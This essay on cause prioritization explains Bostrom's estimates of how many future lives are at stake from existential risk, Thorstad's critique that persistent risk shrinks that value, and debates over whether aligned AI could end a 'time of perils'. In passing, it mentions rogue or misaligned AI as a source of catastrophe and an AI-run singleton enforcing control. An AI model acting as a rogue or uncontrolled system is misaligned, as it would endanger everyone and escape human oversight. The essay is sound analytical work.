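# Estimating the scale of AI risk in cause prioritization: astronomical stakes and their critics

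## Setting up the estimate and counting what is at stake

Cause prioritization means comparing the world's problems to find where an extra year of work or an extra dollar would do the most good. Foundations, career advisers and individual donors do it, many of them in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as they can. Some of them put risks from advanced AI at the top. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* describes how the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rated AI risk in 2016 as over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in the developing world.

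Ratings like this depend heavily on an estimate of scale. An AI catastrophe could prevent all future generations from existing, and those generations may include far more people than are alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempts to estimate how many.

### How a ranking uses scale

A common method scores each problem on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, devised it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a version with exact definitions. Importance, or scale, is how much good people would do by solving the problem, or by solving a given fraction of it. Tractability is the fraction they would solve by doubling the resources that now go to it. Neglectedness depends on how large those resources already are: an extra million dollars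 is a big proportional increase for a field that spends ten million and a trivial one for a field that spends a hundred billion. When one multiplies the three factors, the units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ fraction of problem solved) × (fraction of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a problem whose full solution would save a million lives, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of it. The extra $10 million would then save 10,000 lives, or one life per $1,000. If a full solution would save a billion lives instead and nothing else changed, the cost would fall to $1 per life.

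Scale is multiplied by neglectedness and tractability, and it has no upper limit. The scoring tables that 80,000 Hours uses span six powers of ten between the most and the least neglected problems, and four between the most and the least tractable. A scale estimate twenty or thirty powers of ten above its rivals therefore settles the ranking, unless the chance of making any difference is correspondingly small. The tables also rely heavily on judgement, which counting future people is an attempt to replace with arithmetic. For example, 80,000 Hours treats a cut of 1% in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life each year, and it describes its exchange rates between such different goods as extremely uncertain.

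Few actions are certain to solve a problem, so the method uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as a sure solution to a tenth of it. For AI, the outcome in question is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Let V be the value of the future if no such catastrophe happens, and p the probability that AI causes one. Solving the problem completely is then worth about p × V, and an action that lowers p by a small amount is worth that amount times V. People call V astronomical, and the size of p is a separate dispute.

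### Lives lost per century of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses for each century in which it fails to spread into space, which is slightly different from V. Bostrom set aside an existing estimate of 10^46 lives per century because it assumed that a civilization could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. His calculation uses three inputs. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw enough power from one star for 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating convincing surroundings for it adds little.

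Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power available from each gives 10^55 operations per second. Dividing that by the computing power one brain needs gives 10^38 minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

For readers who doubt that a simulated brain has experiences, or that anyone could build such a computer, Bostrom also gave an estimate for ordinary biological people. If about 10^10 of them lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10^13) fewer lives. That is fifteen powers of ten below the estimate for simulated people. Bostrom said that the exact numbers did not matter for his purposes, only that they were huge.

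Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should take priority over speeding up technological progress, because delaying colonization loses far less than never achieving it. This holds even though, on these figures, hastening colonization by one second is worth 10^29 lives, more than almost any charity could save. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years, which is a low figure given that galaxies last for billions. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/10^9 of that future, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of it in expectation. The two are equal when d is 10 million years, and a longer future would raise that figure. At 10^38 lives per century, a billion years holds 10^45 lives, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth 10^43 lives, while a ten-year delay loses 10^37.

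The number of lives per century cancels out of this comparison, so doubts about stars and brains do not affect it. The comparison does assume that the future will be very long and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Under those assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

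### Totals for the whole future

Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* turned from rates of loss to total losses. The outcomes it counts include extinction, a civilization that never reaches advanced technology, and one that reaches it but uses it poorly. In Bostrom's example of poor use, machine intelligence replaces people and the economy flourishes, but the machines have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. He defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, which leaves room for successors whose lives do have value. Anyone estimating the scale of AI risk has to decide which AI futures count as losing V and which would keep part of it.

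To explain why the loss is so large, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, and civilization has so far used only a tiny fraction of the time it might have.

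Bostrom's lowest total excludes space settlement and simulated minds. It assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites an estimate that around 100 billion people have ever lived, so even on this total, future lives would outnumber past ones by a hundred thousand to one. With 10^16 lives at stake, reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is worth 10^8, or a hundred million, lives in expectation.

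His larger totals cover the part of the universe that humanity could reach, which he estimates holds about 10^19 stars. If one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years, the total is 10^34 years of life. If minds run on computers around every star for five billion years, the total is 10^54 years. The table lists these totals beside the 2003 rates, which I have extended over a billion years.

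| What Bostrom counts | Lives in total | Value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth (2013) | 10^16 | 10^8 lives |
| Biological people, Virgo Supercluster (2003) | 10^30 | 10^22 lives |
| Biological people, reachable universe (2013) | 10^32 | 10^24 lives |
| Simulated minds, Virgo Supercluster (2003) | 10^45 | 10^37 lives |
| Simulated minds, reachable universe (2013) | 10^52 | 10^44 lives |

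The rows differ by up to 36 powers of ten, so "astronomical" covers a wide range of claims. The first row alone supports a strong argument for work on existential risk, but a modest correction could weaken that argument, while one based on the last row would hold up under almost any correction.

Bostrom's most quoted example uses the last row and contains an arithmetic error. He gives the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being right, which reduces the expected number to 10^50. He then supposes that risk falls by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, which gives 10^30 lives. Bostrom printed the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10^20, so his premises imply ten billion times more than he claimed. Correcting the error strengthens his conclusion. The error also illustrates a practical difficulty with totals this large,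 since the argument reads the same even when the result is wrong by a factor of ten billion.

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from these numbers, which he named maxipok. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as an aid to setting priorities and denied that it was an absolute principle. He also noted that very small probabilities raise unresolved problems.

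### What the count assumes

Four moral premises turn a headcount into a measure of value:

- Value adds up across people, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- A life counts the same whenever it occurs, with no discount for being far away in time.
- Future lives will be worth living.
- Extra people count, so that creating a happy person makes the world better.

Bostrom argued that the first two premises can be relaxed. If part of what matters is diversity, for instance, and a larger population adds less and less of it, the total stays enormous as long as some other part of value keeps adding up. He said that some discounting of the future was tolerable too, though how much depends on its form. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a steady future that never ends is worth only a hundred years of the present. A percentage point of existential risk is then worth a delay of about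 one year, compared with ten million years in the undiscounted calculation. Many philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it lies in the future, so this does not refute the argument, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the premise about discounting. A steady risk of catastrophe in later centuries would shrink the total in much the same way.

Bostrom called the assumption that future lives will be worth living a weak, or undemanding, one, because people commonly think present lives are worth living and a civilization able to settle the galaxies could surely arrange minimally good conditions. An essay from the Sentience Institute collects arguments on whether the long-term future will be good. Its author would move some resources from preventing extinction to improving the quality of future lives, to the extent that the doubts are persuasive. The estimate is unusually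 sensitive to this assumption. If the average life had slightly negative value, multiplying that value by 10^52 would give an astronomical harm, and preventing extinction would make things worse.

Some reasons to avoid extinction don't depend on this counting. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Someone with this view may care deeply about AI risk, but the view provides no number to use in the formula for good done per dollar.

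### If only existing people count

The premise that extra people count comes from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Defenders of a person-affecting view reject this premise. They hold that only the well-being of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters, so creating extra happy people adds no value. On that view, the estimate should not count the generations who would never be born.

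Bostrom worked through the consequences in the last part of his 2003 paper. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That is 240 billion years of life, about one four-millionth of the total for Earth alone. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would equal saving 60 million people of average age, still among the largest things a philanthropist could hope to achieve. Cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point would equal saving 60. Bostrom concluded that existential risk would be a very important concern on this view, though not a completely dominating one, and he likened its scale to that of poverty, hunger and disease.

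But he added that medical advances might let some people alive today live long enough to benefit from space settlement, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. If extra years and expanded mental powers do not lose their value as they accumulate, the expected benefit to people now alive is astronomical again. They can benefit only if they survive until the technology arrives, so someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait. This makes speed important again.

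Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied that reasoning to AI. His simplest model compares never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with launching it at once. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which works out to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

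(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence lengthened the remaining 40 years only to 60, it would drop to 33%.

In his later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the danger. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 20%, it is about eight months. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens these delays to 11.3 and 2.6 years.

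In the simple model, when the AI risk is low, each year of waiting reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years. This is the 35 expected years lost to a 2.5% chance of dying before the 1,400 years begin, minus the year lived in the meantime. Each percentage point of AI risk reduces life expectancy by 14 years, so lowering the risk by one point justifies a delay of about five months. In the 2003 result, which used the total view, the same reduction justified a delay of ten million years. The results differ because Bostrom changed whose lives he counted, not because he had become less worried about extinction.

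The simple model values a 1,400-year life at exactly 35 times a 40-year one, although few people would stake their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. Bostrom's later models correct for this only moderately. He also left out digital minds with moral status, along with other questions he labelled "arcane". The largest omission is future generations. A footnote allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people killed, so a 97% chance that everyone dies gets the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. The calculation therefore omits the difference between most people dying and everyone dying, which Parfit thought was the greatest difference.

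Bostrom acknowledges much of this. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned an analysis from the impersonal perspective but postponed it because of length. He told readers who objected that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The paper also states that its analysis does not on its own imply support for any policy.

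The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these disclaimers too convenient. He accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste while leaving himself room to say, when challenged, that he was only calculating. His more substantial objection is that the model misdescribes even the people it counts, because it leaves out that many of them care whether humanity continues. Bostrom discusses concern for others only among people now alive, and he expects the concern of the old for the young and of the young for the old to roughly cancel. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to show this, but his objection doesn't need one, because if people want humanity to outlast them, a model of their life expectancy cannot establish which risks serve their interests. He also wants a solid majority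 of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble, a condition Bostrom does not mention.

Häggström also distrusts the total view's numbers. In a 2016 book, he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point literally. He now says the same of the 2026 paper, more forcefully.

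## Adjusting for risk in later centuries

Bostrom's totals describe what humanity could achieve if nothing destroyed it first. Preventing a catastrophe this century keeps that future possible, but another catastrophe could follow in any later century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that accounting for these later risks greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction, and reduces it most for people who think the danger is high. He is arguing against the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high value.

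Many people who accept that thesis also accept existential risk pessimism, the claim that existential risk this century is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Thorstad uses 20% in his examples. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that pessimism conflicts with the thesis, although the two seem to support each other because people usually do more about likely threats than unlikely ones.

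### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, whom he credits in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). It assumes that every century has the same value v, that every century carries the same probability r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity's chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the world is

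v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth four times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survivors get v for this century and then have the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r, which makes v/r in all. The action is therefore worth

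fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Harris explains why in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper. Halving a high risk removes more risk than halving a low one, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth one century.

If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, v is 800 billion years of life, and a 10% cut in risk is worth 80 billion, which is still a lot. But unlike Bostrom's argument, this model does not assign enormous value to minute reductions in risk. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level is worth about ten months of one person's life. *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

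### Changing what the action does

Comparing reductions in percentage points makes the pessimist's position worse, though a pessimist might ask for this comparison because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. Each point removed is worth 0.01 × v/r, so going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Which comparison is fairer depends on how hard each reduction is. Like f, tractability in the ranking formula is a fraction of the problem, so f fits that formula better than percentage points do.

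The figure of 0.05v comes to 40 billion years of life. In Bostrom's calculation for people alive in 2003, a reduction in risk of one percentage point was worth 2.4 billion years. At a constant 20% risk, then, counting all future generations increases the estimate by a factor of less than 20.

The action might also reduce risk in later centuries. If it cuts risk by the same fraction f in every century, forever, its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the original risk per century. At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth 5/9 of v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. Eliminating risk for only the next N centuries adds N times v. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded now could affect risk millions of years later. On these figures, even a very durable institution would probably fall short of astronomical value unless it removed nearly all the risk.

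Multiplying a century's value by (1 − r)^i works like a discount rate, and a 20% risk per century is equivalent to discounting at about 0.22% a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive a similar discount from economic models of individuals and families. A selfish person discounts the future for both the risk of their own death and the risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts only for extinction, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction. They conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will grow more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

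They allow one exception, for cases where people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. Thorstad's examples all fall under this exception, and in the Simple Model a higher r doesn't change the value of a proportional cut. The paradox applies better to slow investments. Research that first lowers risk after ten more centuries at 20% is worth about a tenth as much as an equal cut now. The paradox seems a weak explanation of why governments neglect extinction if perceived risk is near Thorstad's figure. A risk of 20% a century adds only about 0.22% a year to the discount rate, and Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use rates of around 5%.

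### If value grows steadily

Future centuries may hold more people, with longer and better lives. To account for this, Thorstad lets the value of the i-th century grow linearly (i × v), quadratically (i² × v) or cubically (i³ × v), where v is the value of the first century. In each case, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fr/(1 − r) times the value of the world, where r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth one fortieth of the world's value.

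| Value of a 10% cut this century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 7.5 × 10^7 v |

Growth makes little difference in the first column because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from it. Under cubic growth, the hundredth century is worth a million times as much as the present one, but at 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a one in five billion chance of surviving to the end of it. Growth matters much more when risk is lower. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts risk at 0.2% per century should value the same proportional cut in risk about 11,000 times more highly than someone who puts it at 20%.

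### A time of perils

Pessimists can avoid this result if risk is high now but will not stay high. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the perilous period. Suppose the period lasts N centuries at risk r, and the post-peril risk is r_l per century. A safe world is then worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

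fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and is always less than v. The second covers everything afterwards. The action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity reaches the safe world only if it also survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the perilous period is 20%.

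| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century period followed by a 0.1% risk. His formula and table give 16.)

Reducing existential risk has high value only if the period of high risk is short and the risk afterward is very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, spending heavily on survival makes sense, because the person will probably go on to live a long life. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is about 4 in 10^36, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

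A short perilous period also restores the ordinary view that bigger risks deserve more attention. The product r(1 − r)^(N−1) in the main term rises with r until r reaches 1/N. With N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, cutting the current risk by 10% is worth 2v if that risk is 2% and 16v if it is 20%. Pessimism about the present therefore conflicts with the astronomical value thesis only when it extends to later centuries. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect risk to fall and finds them weak, but he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perilous period.

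Centuries are also a coarse unit for AI, where a policy might matter for only a few years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses years instead. It allows any path of risk over time, several patterns of growth (including logistic growth, in which value rises quickly and then levels off), and effects of any duration. For example, the effect of a law restricting computing power for AI could be short-lived if lawmakers overturn it after five years.

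In a worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century (about 20% in total), then 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of present value. If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth 2.5 years, half the five years it covers, as in the Simple Model.

### If value jumps early

Thorstad's growth models start slowly, which matters a great deal when humanity may not last long. A civilization with advanced technology might instead become vastly larger within a few centuries and then level off. Suppose each century from the tenth onward is worth 10^9 v, and the risk stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut this century is then worth about

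f × 10^9 × (0.8)^9 v = 1.3 × 10^7 v,

or 13 million times the present century. No time of perils is needed. Even if the jump has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the cut is worth about 13v.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that Earth can support 10^10 lives per century and the solar system 10^19, a billionfold difference that is small by the standards of this debate. When he recalculates their totals with a 20% risk per century, the solar system's future still holds 4 × 10^19 expected lives. He generously assumes that the solar system is full from the start, but the result shows that a constant high risk limits how many centuries humanity can expect without limiting how much value each century can hold.

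The result depends heavily on timing. If the jump comes in the fiftieth century, a 10% cut is worth about 1,800v, and if it comes in the hundredth, the jump adds less than 0.03v. This supports Thorstad's caution that expansion into space must begin soon to help the argument. He also notes that forecasters expect the human population to shrink, and that even a spacefaring population would have to be unusually committed to expansion to settle space in every direction at once for many centuries. He considers indefinite exponential growth implausible because income per person, growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Even if incomes did grow that much, well-being would not rise in proportion.

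These are good reasons to doubt that a jump is likely. But the chance of the billionfold jump would have to be less than about one in a hundred million to bring the value of the cut back to the Simple Model's 0.1v. The population forecasts are also a weaker guide to futures with advanced AI, because they describe humans deciding how many children to have. Thorstad excludes digital minds from his estimates, and he accepts that digital populations programmed to value expansion could come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

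### What the usual estimates leave out

*Three mistakes* applies the same reasoning to published estimates, beginning with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The total number of future lives behind that figure requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. If risk stays at 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 50 lives in expectation.

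Thorstad calls it a mistake to use cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point over the whole period, when people today can mostly affect only the risk in their own and nearby centuries. This is a fair criticism of how Bostrom presents the number, but it does not refute his argument, which requires only some chance that later centuries will be safe for reasons other than today's action. If that chance is one in a thousand, the reduction is worth 100,000 lives.

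Another omission is background risk, the danger from every cause that an action does not address. A 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. It assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In its most favourable model, saving a year of life cost between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending lowered biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100. An estimate for AI that multiplies p by V also omits background risk unless V already allows for other catastrophes.

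Thorstad's remaining criticism is that these estimates count how many people a place could support, not how many will live there. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's illustration of ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years implies 5 × 10^16 lives. It is speculative both to project one fertility rate over such a long period and to assume that the population will stay near its maximum.

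Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people begin spreading through space after a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's example, reducing extinction risk beats a good global health programme if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, as Thorstad supposes, expansion slows to 0.5% of the speed of light and the threshold falls to about 0.145% per century.

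Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections are far too small to offset the astronomical stakes. The pseudonymous blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else would have killed humanity before it got there, which together reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100. A 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population as possible reduces it by another factor of 100. After both reductions, a 0.01% chance of Bostrom's 10^52 lives still gives an expected 10^44 lives.

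The reply also identifies a weakness in how Thorstad's models handle uncertainty. They make very long futures extremely unlikely, but only for someone who is sure of the level of risk. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk is 20% per century and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.02%. With constant value, a 10% cut is still worth 0.1v. With quadratic growth, it is worth about 50,000v instead of 4.5v, and nearly all of that comes from the low-risk case.

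How well the reply works depends on the starting total. The same two corrections reduce Bostrom's lowest figure from 10^16 lives to 10^12, and removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is then worth 10,000 lives. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so a donor could save 10,000 lives for about $50 million. At that total, the choice between bed nets and reducing risk depends on how much the reduction would cost.

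## Judging whether risk will fall after advanced AI

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, preventing a catastrophe this century probably secures only a short future. The time of perils hypothesis would change that, but Thorstad points out that pessimists' own reasoning seems to count against it. They think risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. Pessimists therefore need to explain how people will soon learn to control such technologies well enough to cut risk from 20% to something like 0.01% per century.

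### Wisdom, wealth and space

*High risk, low reward* examines three explanations. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who is often credited with the idea of a time of perils, thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that may yet acquire virtues such as unity and patience.

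Thorstad finds this short of detail, so he examines how much unity and patience could each contribute. A unified world would weigh harm to everyone, whereas each country now weighs mainly harm to its own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity would make reducing risk at most twenty times as important. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. A twentyfold increase in concern could produce a larger or smaller fall in risk, so the calculation does not refute Ord, but it leaves him without a mechanism for a fall of the required size.

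Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a mechanism. In his economic model, society divides its workers between producing consumption goods (C) and producing safety (H), and existential risk is proportional to

C^ε ÷ H^β,

where ε and β are constants. If both outputs double, risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β), so growth can make the world more dangerous. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, the best allocation of resources lowers risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern that some economists also expect of pollution and call a Kuznets curve.

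Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption drives the risks that worry pessimists most. Rogue AI and engineered pandemics come from advances in technology, which improves both sectors in the model, so a result about consumption may not apply to these risks. Safety research can also create dangers. Ord opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people could use the same methods to direct asteroids towards Earth. The proof also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, while in practice each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

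Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and natural risk at one in ten thousand, so removing every natural danger would lower his total only from about 16.67% to 16.66%. An AI or a deliberate pandemic capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settling other star systems would give better protection, but people will not have spread that far for many millennia, which is too late to make the perilous period short.

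Space could matter more later. A civilization that eliminated every danger of its own making would still face a risk of about one in ten thousand (0.01%) until it dealt with natural dangers. That is the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table.

### How advanced AI could end the perilous period

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that aligned AI would itself end the perilous period, because that argument raises too many questions about AI for a single paper. Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals people intend. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI might put civilization under the control of a single body able to manage all existential risks. Such a body could stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon or a dangerous rival AI, which no present government can do everywhere.

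Other versions rely on better defences and more durable institutions. Human institutions drift as members die and their successors change their minds. An AI system could store exact copies of itself in many places and check the working version against them, so it might enforce the same rules for as long as civilization lasts.

Carl Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%. He argues that this probability makes civilization's life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as it would be if safety were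 certain. For example, halving a billion years reduces it by less than a third of an order of magnitude.

AI may also be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, separates state risks, such as nuclear war, which continue for as long as people are exposed to them, from transition risks, which arise while the world changes from one condition to another. Owen Cotton-Barratt illustrates transition risk with a sailor who must at some point put up a sail. Suppose the attempt carries a 50% risk of falling overboard, nothing else is dangerous, and there is a one-in-three chance that the sailor makes the attempt in the next century. The risk for that century is then about 17%, close to the pessimist's figure. But if the sailor survives the attempt, the danger is over. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumptions about timing, the chance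 that the fatal attempt comes in the hundredth century is about 0.01%.

A critic in the same discussion replied that nuclear weapons were once a new technology too, and the danger from them has lasted. AI could follow that pattern if many groups keep building powerful systems, any of which might fail. *Extinction risk and longtermism* acknowledges that some risk might persist unless a benign AI gains a permanent advantage over its competitors. The view that AI risk is one-off therefore depends partly on Bostrom's single body, or on something that serves the same function.

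### What has to be true

David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities breaks the AI argument into 18 premises, in four groups:

- Existential risk is high now, mainly because of AI, but other dangers will not destroy humanity before someone builds aligned AI (six premises).
- Aligned AI reduces every existential risk to a very low level and keeps it there (five premises).
- The long future that follows is large and good, for animals and digital minds as well as people (five premises).
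- Value adds up across lives, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones (two premises).

Bernard finds reasons for doubt in every group. An AI able to stop engineered pandemics might still be unable to prevent a war between great powers, and making AI safe might mean making it less capable. Detecting every attempt to build a weapon might take more surveillance than people would accept. A terrorist group or a dictator could also gain control of AI that obeys its developers. Even if AI removed these dangers, people might choose not to settle space, or might settle it and take factory farming with them.

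Bernard concludes that a low credence in the whole case is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone should be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. To illustrate, he supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%, and at 90% it is 15%, so the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities assigned to the premises. He warns against taking these numbers literally, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics is more likely to be able to contain a rival AI.

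The calculation also includes premises that aren't part of the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad already grants that risk is high now and that future lives count. The premises about the quality of the future affect the value of survival but not whether risk falls. That leaves the five premises in the second group. Their joint probability would be about 3% if each had a probability of 50%, and about 24% if each had a probability of 75%.

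When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard said his credences in this group felt the most fragile, especially about whether AI could sharply reduce other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers. As he states it, this premise requires people or their AI systems to know of every existential risk and have a plan for it in time. That seems stricter than necessary, since a civilization with good general defences could survive some dangers it had not foreseen.

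### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

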